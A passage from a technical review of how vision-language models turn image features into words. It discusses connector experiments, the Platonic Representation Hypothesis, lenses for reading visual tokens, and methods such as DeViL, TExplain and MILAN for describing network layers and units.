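BEiT usually led to the wrong name, but its mistakes were about as close to the truth as the other encoders'. Merullo and colleagues conclude that all three encoders transfer visual properties about equally well, but that only those trained with labels or captions reliably transfer category names.

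The Wu-Palmer scores are weak support for this. The score of 0.80 is only slightly above the 0.76 for animals picked at random, because any two of these animals share much of their path through WordNet. The property precision is better evidence, at 0.89 against 0.71 for random choice. It is still below that of the other two encoders, although captions that simply named the right animal also raise their scores.

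The average also hides large differences between animals. GPT-J named the rhinoceros in only 4 per cent of BEiT's captions, but the precision was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for random choice. For hippopotamuses it was 0.80 against 0.47. Precision was below chance for chimpanzees (0.83 against 0.86) and German shepherds (0.76 against 0.88), which GPT-J never named from BEiT's tokens. BEiT seems to have conveyed the difference between a large savanna animal and a small furry one much better than the difference between two furry animals.

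The test also does not show directly which properties reached GPT-J. If GPT-J writes "elephant" for a rhinoceros, the caption gets credit for every property the two animals share, including size, colour and habitat, though the dry grass in the background might have been enough to prompt the word. When Merullo and colleagues plotted the encoders' vectors in two dimensions, CLIP and NF-ResNet50 formed tight clusters for each kind of animal, whereas BEiT's clearest grouping was of animals that live in water, which could reflect either their flippers or the water itself.

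The scoring was also flawed because the program split captions at spaces and looked up each word separately. A caption that said "polar bear" would have counted as a near miss, which is probably why every encoder, including CLIP, scored zero on polar bears, blue whales and spider monkeys. This flaw lowers all the accuracies somewhat but can't explain the difference between 59 and 13 per cent.

### Other explanations for the gap

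One of the two confounds Merullo and colleagues name in their own study is the number of visual tokens, which was 144 for CLIP, 2 for NF-ResNet50 and 196 for BEiT. They expected this to matter little, because earlier experiments with Frozen had found that the number of tokens had only small effects, though over a much narrower range. In captioning, at least, the ranking doesn't follow the token counts, since BEiT had the most tokens and the worst captions of the three.

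The other confound is called runoff. GPT-J may add "building a sandcastle" after "the beach" because the phrase is common in text, whether or not the encoder registered a sandcastle. Captions can therefore contain more correct details than the visual tokens supplied. Runoff affects the animal names less, because the name is usually the first part of the caption that depends on the picture.

A third possibility is that BEiT encodes categories in a form that a matrix cannot translate for GPT-J. To check, Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders' vectors. On COCO's 80 kinds of object, the probes did worse with BEiT than with the other two encoders but far better than with random weights, so at least part of the gap is already present in the encoder. Categories that a probe could find generally also appeared in the captions.

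The probe results don't fully fit the idea that BEiT encodes coarse properties well and fine categories badly, because BEiT came no closer to the other encoders on broad classes such as "vehicle" than on narrow ones such as "bus". On CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, BEiT even beat NF-ResNet50 on the narrow categories, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.57 against 0.47. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution. So BEiT's vectors contain a fair amount of category information, though less of it, or in a less accessible form, than those of encoders trained to sort pictures by category.

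### A newer encoder without words

BEiT dates from 2021, and a better encoder might have closed the gap. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected DINOv2, a stronger encoder that also learned from pictures alone, to three newer language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They did the same with CLIP and with SigLIP, another encoder trained on pictures and text, and in each case trained only the connector. GPT-4o then rated captions of 300 pictures on a scale from 1 to 10.

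| Language model | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 4.30 | 6.60 | 6.75 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 4.46 | 6.79 | 6.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.54 | 7.08 | 6.77 |

DINOv2 averaged 4.4, and the other two encoders averaged 6.8. The gap is nearly the same with all three language models, so it probably comes from the encoder. Krojer and colleagues attribute it to the lack of language in DINOv2's training. Qwen2-VL, a finished vision-language model with much more training, scored 8.5.

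This is not a strict replication of LiMBeR. The connector was a three-layer perceptron, and it learned from much richer descriptions, with training captions that averaged 167 words. If anything, both changes should have helped DINOv2. The rating is also a single judgment of quality, so it can't show whether DINOv2's captions failed on names, as BEiT's did, or on something else.

Captions could be detailed even though average scores were low. For a photograph of a city square, the system with DINOv2 and LLaMA3 described the golden façade, the clock tower and the fountain, and scored 7. When Krojer and colleagues compared individual visual tokens with a language model's vectors for words in context, DINOv2's tokens matched relevant words about as often as CLIP's did. DINOv2's weaker captions therefore can't be explained by its tokens having no meaningful match in the language model.

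### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

BEiT and DINOv2 were trained without language, and the language models were trained without pictures. A popular explanation for why such a simple connector works is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The proposed reason is that pictures and text are both produced by the same world, and good models of either capture its structure. A connector would then need to do little more than rotate and stretch one set of vectors to fit the other.

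The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Take n pictures with captions. For each picture i, find the k pictures whose vectors are most similar to it, and call this set N(i). Then find the k captions whose vectors in the language model are most similar to caption i, and call that set N′(i). The alignment score is the average overlap:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If the picture of a sandpiper and its caption both have stints and plovers as neighbours, the overlap is high. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10 neighbours, the neighbours of unrelated vectors would overlap by about 1 per cent. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap rises as models get better.

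Wang, Isola and Cheung, two of whom co-wrote the original proposal, added evidence from text-only models in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025). They compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights with DINOv2. They had each model continue a caption for 128 tokens and averaged the vectors produced along the way, which raised alignment compared with using only the caption's vectors. A prompt to imagine seeing the caption raised alignment further, and under that prompt larger models aligned better with DINOv2. A prompt to imagine hearing the caption lowered alignment with DINOv2 and raised it with an audio encoder.

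One of their examples shows part of the effect. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a Malaysian dish, the plain continuation was about Thailand, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard species and a cultural centre. When the prompt asked the model to imagine seeing, it described fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours became other dishes. Adding random visual words to captions lowered alignment, so the descriptions have to suit the scene. The score therefore measures whether a model relates descriptions of pictures to one another roughly as a vision model relates the pictures. That is interesting in a network that has never processed an image, but it falls short of showing that the two spaces have the same shape.

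Researchers have also questioned the measurements. Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that confounders can make representations seem to converge. For example, wider models have higher similarity scores. Merullo and colleagues had already found that a related measure did not predict LiMBeR's results. They correlated the similarities among pictures of ten animals with the similarities among their captions in GPT-J. The correlations were very low for all the image encoders, and BEiT looked unexpectedly similar to a random network, although its captions were much better than the random network's.

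### The argument that the spaces can't be aligned

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that vision and language representations are linearly unalignable and will stay so at any scale. They represent a visual concept by averaging an encoder's vectors for several pictures of it. Let vᵢ be the vector for concept i in one space and wᵢ its vector in the other. They prove that a linear map T with T(vᵢ) = wᵢ for every concept exists if and only if

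Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0, for every choice of numbers aᵢ

In other words, every linear relation among the picture vectors has to hold among the word vectors too. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first space, it must also do so in the second. The analogy king − queen = man − woman is one such relation.

The paper then presents two kinds of evidence that the structures differ. In COCO, two photographs of city buildings had a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means two vectors point the same way), while their captions had a similarity of 0.44. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, but their pictures had a similarity of −0.06. Differences above 0.4 occurred in about 2 per cent of cases. On average, similarities differed about three times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two text models.

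The analogy test used pictures of 746 concepts that appear in 15,455 standard text analogies. Given three terms, text models ranked the correct fourth among the top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, while vision models did so less than 45 per cent of the time. Many of the analogies involve countries and their capitals, and it is hard to see how a handful of photographs could represent a country.

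Gideoni and colleagues attribute both results to the data. Pictures and captions contain different information, and larger models can't remove that difference. For example, a caption that calls a picture "green" doesn't specify the shade.

The mathematics is less of a problem for a connector than this suggests. Differences in similarity rule out only maps that preserve all distances, and LiMBeR's matrix doesn't have to preserve them. A connector maps pictures to text, so the theorem on analogies requires relations among picture vectors to hold among text vectors. Gideoni and colleagues mostly found analogies that hold in text but not in pictures, which would block an exact map from text to pictures instead. Their counterexample also applies in only one direction. No linear map sends the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 to the pairs (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 2), but a map from the pairs to the numbers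 only has to drop the second number of each pair. Similarly, a connector can drop the shade of green in a picture and still map the picture to "green".

An exact map may exist for trivial reasons. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, such as BEiT's, 746 averaged vectors will normally be linearly independent, so some matrix maps every one of them exactly to its word. But a matrix fitted to those concepts could be useless for any others. Gideoni and colleagues recognise this danger, and their better argument is an experiment that tests for it.

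### Leaving out the zebras

Gideoni and colleagues trained connectors on data from which they had removed five concepts: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. One system used a linear layer, trained on COCO captions, to connect an ImageNet classifier's encoder to GPT-2. For each concept, they deleted every pair whose caption contained the word and every picture that a CLIP model classified as likely to show the object. The encoder could still recognise a zebra, because zebras are an ImageNet category. If the encoder's and GPT-2's representation spaces shared a common structure, a matrix fitted to other animals should also have mapped the encoder's representation of a zebra to GPT-2's.

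The system named the missing object in only 1.2 per cent of test pictures, compared with 84.0 per cent when it had trained on the full data. Replacing the single matrix with a perceptron raised the rate only to 2.0 per cent, and an attention-based connector raised it only to 2.2 per cent, so the matrix was not the limiting factor.

LLaVA-1.5, with a classification encoder in place of CLIP and 15 missing concepts, did better, scoring 21.5 per cent against 87.3. One possible reason was that a caption about a bathroom may mention a toothbrush anyway. But when Gideoni and colleagues asked only for the main object, the score was still 19.6. A stricter filter roughly halved the scores, so some pairs may have slipped past the original one. They also say that scale may be part of the reason, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about persistence. They didn't test models larger than 7 billion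 weights, so that claim rests mainly on the argument about information.

A separate experiment compared 37 LLaVA models trained with different encoders. The models whose encoder vectors aligned better with the language model's, by the neighbour measure, did better on four tests that vision-language models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. This is only a correlation, and training on captions could plausibly improve both alignment and scores.

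### How LiMBeR fits

A strong version of the Platonic hypothesis fits LiMBeR's results badly. If capable vision and language models converged on the same structure whatever they learned from, BEiT should have done nearly as well as its label-tuned version. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that BEiT was not capable enough, and alignment does seem to rise with scale, but captions from DINOv2, a better encoder, were still well behind.

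Gideoni and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with LiMBeR than their title suggests. Nobody filtered the three million web captions used to train LiMBeR, and they mention most common animals many times, so a matrix that worked largely as a dictionary could have produced the same accuracies. Explaining the near misses doesn't require shared structure either. A matrix maps similar vectors to similar vectors, so if BEiT gives rhinoceroses and elephants similar vectors, GPT-J will receive similar tokens for both and may well write "elephant" for a rhinoceros.

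However, some of the failures in the zebra experiment are hard to explain if the connector is only a dictionary. One LLaVA model that had never trained on a captioned zebra described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". Another caption described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust. The names are wrong, but the descriptions correctly combine the properties of objects that the connector had never been fitted to. Gideoni and colleagues themselves think that weaker versions of the Platonic hypothesis, with partial alignment, are likely to be true. Partial alignment would explain both these captions and BEiT's mistakes.

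A caption that doesn't name the spoon-billed sandpiper is therefore poor evidence about whether the encoder can distinguish it. If the connector's training data contained no captioned examples of the species, the system would most likely name a similar bird that did appear there, even if the encoder separated the two species perfectly. A few captioned examples may be enough to change this. In an early run of the LLaVA experiment, about 20 pairs containing the spelling "tooth brush" escaped the filter, and the model then detected toothbrushes much more often.

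## Where does the translation into words happen?

In LiMBeR, either the matrix turns the encoder's vectors into something like words, or GPT-J does most of the translating in its own layers. If visual tokens already resemble words when they enter the language model, a researcher can read them at that point, before the language model has added anything.

Researchers who looked for words in visual tokens have come to opposite conclusions, partly because they compared the tokens with different vectors.

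### Three ways to read a visual token

The embedding lens compares a visual token with the language model's word embeddings. If h is the visual token and e_w is the embedding of the word w, each word gets the score

score(w) = (h · e_w) / (‖h‖ ‖e_w‖)

This is the cosine similarity, so the lengths of the vectors don't matter. The highest-scoring words, usually five, serve as the description.

The logit lens uses the output end of the language model instead. To predict the next word, a language model multiplies its final activations by an output matrix that has one row, u_w, for each word. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying this last step to activations from earlier layers, as if the model stopped there. For activations h at any layer, the score is

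score(w) = u_w · h

Because the output matrix predicts the next word, the logit lens sometimes returns a word that would follow the content of a patch. Krojer and colleagues found that it gave "potato" for a patch containing the written word "couch". The score also grows with the length of h. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a few visual tokens with very large activations therefore dominate heat maps that show where in a picture a word scores highest.

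Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions of picture regions, such as "the door of a pickup truck", through the language model. At each of eight layers, they stored up to 20 vectors for every vocabulary token, taken from different descriptions. LatentLens searches across all the stored layers for the vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token, then returns their words and the phrases they came from. For one patch of a church tower, it returned "clocks", from "large tower with clocks".

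Context matters because a word has only one embedding, so "bill" starts with the same vector whether it means a bird's bill, an invoice or a proposed law. After several layers, the vector for "bill" in a phrase about a wader reflects the bird meaning. A visual token for the sandpiper's bill could plausibly lie near that later vector without lying near the original embedding.

### Neurons that turn pictures into words

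Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, applied the embedding lens to the BEiT version of LiMBeR. For 1,000 COCO pictures, they found the five words nearest to each visual token and used CLIPScore to measure how well those words fitted the picture. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for words nearest to random vectors and 23.62 for GPT-J's captions. The researchers concluded that the matrix's output carries no readable meaning and that the translation happens inside GPT-J.

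They then looked for the units in GPT-J that perform this translation. Each of GPT-J's 28 blocks contains a layer of 16,384 units, or neurons. When unit k has activation A_k, it adds the vector A_k w_k to the running total that later layers take as input, where w_k is fixed by training. Multiplying w_k by the output matrix shows which words the unit makes more likely. One unit in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and made "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely.

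To find such units, Schwettmann and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to the first noun in a caption by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the noun's score changes with that activation. Most of the top units were in layers 5 to 10. About half of them promoted mostly recognisable English words, and these words fitted the picture better than words from units chosen for other pictures (CLIPScore 23.43 against 21.74).

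Switching off 6,400 of the top-scoring units, about 1.4 per cent of the total, reduced the probability of the noun by 80 per cent on average. Switching off as many random units in the same layers had little effect. The size of the drop is less surprising because the units were selected by a score that approximates how switching off a unit affects the noun. In a separate test on 12 kinds of object, the patches where these units were most active overlapped with the object's outline in the picture more than they did for random units.

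Units inside GPT-J clearly help turn visual input into words, but this doesn't show that the visual tokens start out meaningless. The units could equally be converting a vector that already means "horse" into a prediction of the word "horse".

### Comparing the tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models: nine frozen systems of their own and six ready-made ones. They sampled 100 patches per model and used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five words from each lens related to the patch. Averaged over models and layers, the share of visual tokens judged interpretable was 68 per cent with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the embedding lens and 24 per cent with the logit lens.

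The stored vectors also show which layer of the language model the visual tokens most resemble. At the input, most of the visual tokens' nearest neighbours came from layer 8 in OLMo-7B with SigLIP and layer 16 in Qwen2-7B with SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six ready-made models.

This largely explains the earlier negative result. Schwettmann and colleagues compared visual tokens with isolated words at the input, but the tokens most closely matched words that the language model had already processed in context. For example, with LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2, which like BEiT learned without words, the logit lens made 7.2 per cent of tokens interpretable, while LatentLens made 77.4 per cent interpretable.

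But GPT-J and BEiT were not among the 15 models, so we are inferring that their visual tokens would also have been readable. The language model also matters. The embedding lens gave interpretable words for 34 to 62 per cent of input tokens in the systems built on OLMo, but for less than 20 per cent in those built on Qwen2. Schwettmann and colleagues might have got a positive result with the same method if they had used OLMo.

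The logit lens is similarly misleading when researchers use it to find the layer where translation happens. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches of a plate produced "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. This doesn't establish that translation is gradual, because the logit lens compares activations with vectors suited to the last layer and could miss the same content in earlier layers. It can also fail in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches at layers 26 to 28 produced commas, "a" and "in" until the researchers removed a component that text and visual tokens shared. The same patches then produced "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

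### What the 68 per cent includes

GPT-5's standard was lenient. One related word out of five was enough. The word could name something visible in the patch, a loosely connected idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. About two thirds or more of the accepted words named something visible in the patch.

Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5 against their own judgments in 1,020 cases and agreed with it in 84.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

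κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their κ was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51 per cent. GPT-5 is therefore a reasonable substitute for these annotators, though they also developed the method.

A more serious worry is that LatentLens can only return words from descriptions of pictures, and some of those words will fit almost any picture. Krojer and colleagues' variations on OLMo with CLIP help estimate the size of this effect. The last column below gives the average number of top-five words that matched those of the standard system.

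| Version | Interpretable tokens | Shared words (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Single matrix as connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |

In a separate run, a connector that had barely started training scored 11.7 per cent, so the choice of descriptions alone doesn't produce a score near 68 per cent. However, the system that learned only to say whether an object was in the top or bottom half scored 38.1 per cent, because of a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". A score in that range is therefore weak evidence of how much of the picture the tokens convey. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, two of the larger ready-made models, scored only 33 to 35 per cent.

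The encoder was the same CLIP in every row, so the low score for "top" or "bottom" also shows that the resemblance to words depends on what the connector learned to do. Training on captions moved CLIP's vectors towards the language model's vectors for related words, and a single matrix was enough to do this. The individual words are less reliable, since a new random seed changed half of them.

We also shouldn't expect every visual token to be readable. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 60 per cent of the visual tokens in the models studied carried information specific to the picture. The others were nearly identical from picture to picture. One such group was closest to the word fragment "jav" whatever the picture showed. Removing the groups that attract attention without carrying content left LLaVA-1.5's average score unchanged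 at about 52.7.

### How much processing do visual tokens need?

If the connector has already done the translation, the language model should not need to process the visual tokens much further. Fan and colleagues tested this by skipping the steps in which visual tokens exchange information and pass through the language model's ordinary layers, while still letting the words of the question and answer draw on those tokens. Results on most standard tests barely changed. The skipped steps helped only on a small group of tests that depend heavily on visual detail. Fan and colleagues also argue that visual tokens could enter the language model directly at its middle layers, which fits the Mid-Layer Leap.

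*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) comes closer to Schwettmann's view. It describes visual tokens at the input as raw representations without linguistic structure, which the language model gradually reshapes. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used the same data to train systems that put visual tokens in the input and systems that supply fresh visual vectors at each layer. In the first kind, visual tokens changed smoothly from layer to layer, most of all in the later layers. These systems also did better, especially at reading text in pictures, which the researchers attribute to visual tokens exchanging information inside the language model. A word often spans several patches, so it makes sense that the tokens would need to be combined.

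Fan and colleagues, however, found that skipping this exchange made little difference, even on tests of reading text. They removed steps from models that were already trained, whereas Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared models trained with and without the exchange. A model may need the exchange to learn a good connector and then do fairly well without it.

The amount of change also depends on whether the language model itself has trained on pictures. In Krojer and colleagues' frozen systems, visual tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their original vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model trained on pictures, the similarity of visual tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained every part of their systems, so their visual tokens should change more than those in the frozen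 systems.

Even in the frozen systems, the language model may add something despite the high similarity. Visual token vectors there are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors. Adding the same vector to each changes the direction of the longer one much less, so part of the apparent stability may be due to length.

### Attention heads that read text in pictures

The strongest evidence for early linguistic content comes from *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, September 2026), which started with optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text in images. Each head in an attention layer takes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, multiplies it by a matrix W_V and then by a matrix W_O, and adds the result to the vector at the current position.

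Feucht and colleagues put random English words on photographs, asked four vision-language models to transcribe them, and recorded which attention heads' outputs most strongly promoted the correct word. These heads were mostly in late layers. Replacing the outputs of the top 10 per cent of heads with their averages destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads in late layers did less damage.

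The same heads also worked on patches without text. When Feucht and colleagues forced the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers". They then added up the matrices of the selected heads,

L = Σ W_O W_V

and applied the logit lens to Lh instead of h. This verbalization lens gives readable words from layer 0, where visual tokens enter the language model. A patch of sky gave "cloud", for example, although the plain logit lens produced mostly noise there.

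A trained probe of this size could have learned the words from labelled examples, which was Hewitt and Liang's worry. L involves no such training because it consists of weights that the language model already uses, and Feucht and colleagues selected the heads only by their ability to read printed words. The lens matched or outperformed LatentLens on all four models, and scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. That model's low LatentLens score therefore reflects the limits of LatentLens more than those of the visual tokens.

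Feucht and colleagues also ran the lens backwards to edit what a model describes. For a word w they computed v_w = L⁺u_w, where L⁺ is an approximate inverse of L that ignores its weakest directions. To replace an ant with an iPod, they changed each visual token to

h′ = h − λ v_ant + αλ v_iPod, where λ = (h · v_ant) / ‖v_ant‖²

Tokens that contain nothing of the ant have a λ near zero and hardly change. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish" on a green plant stem, so the ant's colour and surroundings had remained. In another picture, it described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a classic car, because the wheels, licence plate and driver were still there.

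These edits show that the directions affect the model's output. They don't show when the translation happens, because Feucht and colleagues edited the tokens at every layer. The new object also had to be added at a higher strength than the old one had, four times as high in the ant example. In all four models, the image encoder had been trained together with the rest of the system, so it may have learned to produce word-like vectors during that training. An encoder that has never been trained with a language model might not produce them.

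The location of the heads suggests that both sides are partly right. A visual token can already contain "feathers" in a form that a single matrix can extract, but the language model still relies on late-layer heads to turn this into the word "feathers" in an answer.

### The question can change the visual tokens

In many systems, the picture comes before the question. Each position in a language model can draw only on earlier ones, so the visual tokens are then the same whatever the user asks. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 to see whether it changes how the model represents the objects in a picture.

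Their main pictures contained a few coloured shapes. For a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?", they trained linear probes to predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question referred to that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, probe accuracy started near chance and peaked in the middle to late layers. Without a relevant question, it stayed at chance in every layer, even when the text before the picture listed all the objects.

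Song and colleagues then calculated the average difference between an object's tokens when a question referred to it and when it didn't. Adding this vector to the tokens of a blue cross made the model count two green shapes instead of one. Such edits changed about 60 per cent of correct answers on counting and nearly all on the other tasks, and they also worked on photographs. A vector from one type of question mostly worked for the others, so it seems to mark an object as relevant whatever the question is about.

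Several layers later, the question also strengthened the relevant attribute. A prompt to focus on shape increased the part of each object's tokens that represents its shape, with little effect on colour, and a prompt about colour did the reverse. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer on, the model became less confident in the correct attribute. Freezing also blocks all other later changes to those tokens, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of strengthening the attribute.

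For a describer, this means words read from late visual tokens may partly reflect the question. If a user asks about a bird's bill before showing the picture, "bill" may be easier to read from the tokens. Reading the tokens at the input or putting the picture before the question avoids this problem.

### An observation that would decide it

There is now good evidence that visual tokens often resemble processed text as soon as they enter the language model, at least after training on captions. Researchers still dispute whether the language model uses this resemblance. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether what LatentLens finds affects a model's answers. The language model might instead rely on other information in the same tokens and translate it into words in its own layers, as Schwettmann and colleagues suggested.

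When a single matrix joins a frozen encoder to a frozen language model, editing only the language model's input could show whether the matrix or the language model translates the image into words. One could derive a direction for "horse" from text alone, remove it from the visual tokens at layer 0, and let every later layer run normally. If captions stop mentioning horses but still describe the field and the rider, the language model was using word-like content that the matrix had supplied. If captions still mention the horse after this edit, and stop only when the edit is made at a later layer, such as layer 10, the language model did the translating. The experiment would need a control that removes a random direction of the same size. A caption that still mentions the horse after the layer 0 edit would be harder to interpret than one that doesn't, as null results from edits usually are.

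## How are single layers, regions and units described?

Most of the systems described so far were built to answer questions about pictures. Researchers have also built interfaces to explain existing vision networks, such as a classifier that outputs only labels. These interfaces describe one layer, one region of a picture or one unit at a time. A unit is a single number in a layer's output or, in a convolutional network, a grid of numbers with one for each region. The conservation group could use such a description to check whether its sandpiper classifier relies on the bill or on the mud behind it.

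### One region in one layer

Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, built a describer that works on any layer of a frozen vision network. They call it DeViL, short for Decoding Vision features into Language. In training, it takes captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions and collects the vision network's activations at several layers. Layer l produces a vector g_l(i, j) for each location (i, j), and DeViL averages these over all N locations in the layer:

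ḡ_l = (1/N) Σ g_l(i, j)

A transformer combines the averages with ten learned constants. Its outputs at the positions of those constants serve as prefix tokens for OPT-125M, a small frozen language model. As in ClipCap, the captioning loss trains only the part between the two frozen networks.

To describe one region, a user gives the trained transformer a single vector from one location in one layer. The training input described so far is very different because it includes an average from every layer. Dani and colleagues therefore leave out whole layers and whole locations at random during training, each with a probability of 0.5. The transformer then sometimes receives only one layer, and the averages cover fewer locations and vary more. The table shows the effect on CIDEr scores when the vision network is CLIP.

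| Left out at random in training | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Layers | 73.7 | 83.3 |
| Layers and locations | 75.9 | 86.3 |

Leaving out layers accounts for nearly all of the rise from 4.7 to 75.9. But these scores are for captions of whole pictures, so they hardly test descriptions of single locations, which are the purpose of leaving out locations. CLIP's last layer was the same in all three rows, so a describer that has never had to read a layer on its own can score 4.7 even when the layer contains plenty of information.

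In one example, Dani and colleagues applied DeViL to a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet and chose a location at the bottom left of a photograph. DeViL described that location as "pizza on a wooden table" at the last convolutional layer and as "a plate of food at the table" at a lower layer.

DeViL can also start from a word. For a query such as "pizza", it calculates the probability that the language model would produce the word from each location's vector:

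heat(i, j) = Pr("pizza" | g_l(i, j))

Colouring each location by this probability gives a heat map. The classifier needs no category for the word, so a user can ask for "animal" or "pattern" as easily as "zebra". In a photograph of a zebra, CLIP's ResNet-50 responded strongly to "zebra" in layer 49, to "animal" in layer 39 and to "pattern" in layer 21.

When DeViL's descriptions were compared with cropped pictures, those from layer 21 fitted a crop of 64 by 64 pixels best, while those from layer 49 fitted the full picture of 224 by 224 best, as we would expect if each description reflected how much of the picture its layer had combined. Captions from layer 21 also scored lower than those from layer 49 (34.6 against 71.2 on CIDEr) and used fewer different words (3,374 against 5,228). These differences are less convincing as evidence that lower layers encode only general or simple things, because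 a lower layer may contain details that DeViL can't decode. In that case, the language model will probably produce a common word such as "food".

The heat maps also showed a known fault in CLIP. CLIP-based networks responded to the query "pizza" when a picture contained the written word "pizza", but the ImageNet classifier did not.

Dani and colleagues compared DeViL's maps with those from Grad-CAM, a standard method that uses the gradients of a class score. The tests removed or inserted the highlighted pixels and measured how the class's probability changed. DeViL did worse in five of six comparisons. That isn't very surprising, because a map of where a layer encodes "pizza" doesn't have to match the pixels that determine the classifier's output.

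### A word cloud for a classifier

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier's vectors for the whole picture, taken just before its output layer. A three-layer perceptron, trained on 14 million captioned pictures, converts all 577 × 768 = 443,136 numbers into input for a frozen language model. TExplain then samples 1,000 sentences for each picture, discards the rare words and shows the frequent ones as a word cloud.

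The word clouds suggested that the classifier relied on backgrounds. For fish, "water" was more prominent than the words for the fish. For birds, "tree" and "branch" were among the main words. In some test pictures, the classifier still predicted a kind of bird after the researchers covered the bird with more background.

TExplain also used the words to repair a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the kind of bird correlates with the background. It selected the training pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird", masked the area that matched the word, and continued training the classifier on them. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 89.8 to 95.6 per cent. MaskTune, an earlier method that doesn't use words, reached 95.2 per cent, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between the three runs. TExplain's advantage was that it needed to mask only about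 a quarter of the pictures.

Taghanaki and colleagues argue that counting frequent words reduces the effect of details the language model invents. This works for accidental errors but not for the habitual additions that Merullo and colleagues describe, because those would appear in most of the 1,000 sentences. Human raters counted how many of the ten most frequent words fitted the picture, but a lucky guess by the language model would also pass that test. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend more checks for this kind of bias.

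### Naming single units

MILAN describes what a unit responds to across many pictures. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, first find the 15 pictures that activate a unit most and mark the regions where its activation is highest. They then look for a description d that people would give to this set of regions E but would rarely give to other units:

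score(d) = log Pr(d | E) − 0.2 log Pr(d)

Suppose a unit responds to grass, but only near animals. "Animals" might have a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 for units in general, which gives a score of −1.70. "Grass near animals" might have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001, which gives −1.14. The more specific description scores higher even though it is slightly less likely for these regions.

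The probabilities come from two models, both trained on about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units in seven networks. Such descriptions are expensive to collect, and *CoSy* (2024) argues that relying on them limits MILAN's use for other tasks.

Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN by how closely its descriptions matched human ones for units in a network left out of training. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, it scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks. Captioning without the second term scored 0.27 to 0.34, and Network Dissection, an older method with a fixed list of concepts, scored 0.21 to 0.25. When Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on the same descriptions, it averaged 0.382 across a set of such tests, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap scored 0.381, so DeViL's special design made little difference on this measure. MILAN made some large errors,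 such as describing a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and one for sea life as "similar color patterns".

MILAN has still been useful for finding faults. Hernandez and colleagues studied 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. They searched MILAN's descriptions of the classifiers' units for words such as "face" and "nose", then inspected the matching units by hand. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the unblurred images. Several of the 142 responded mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

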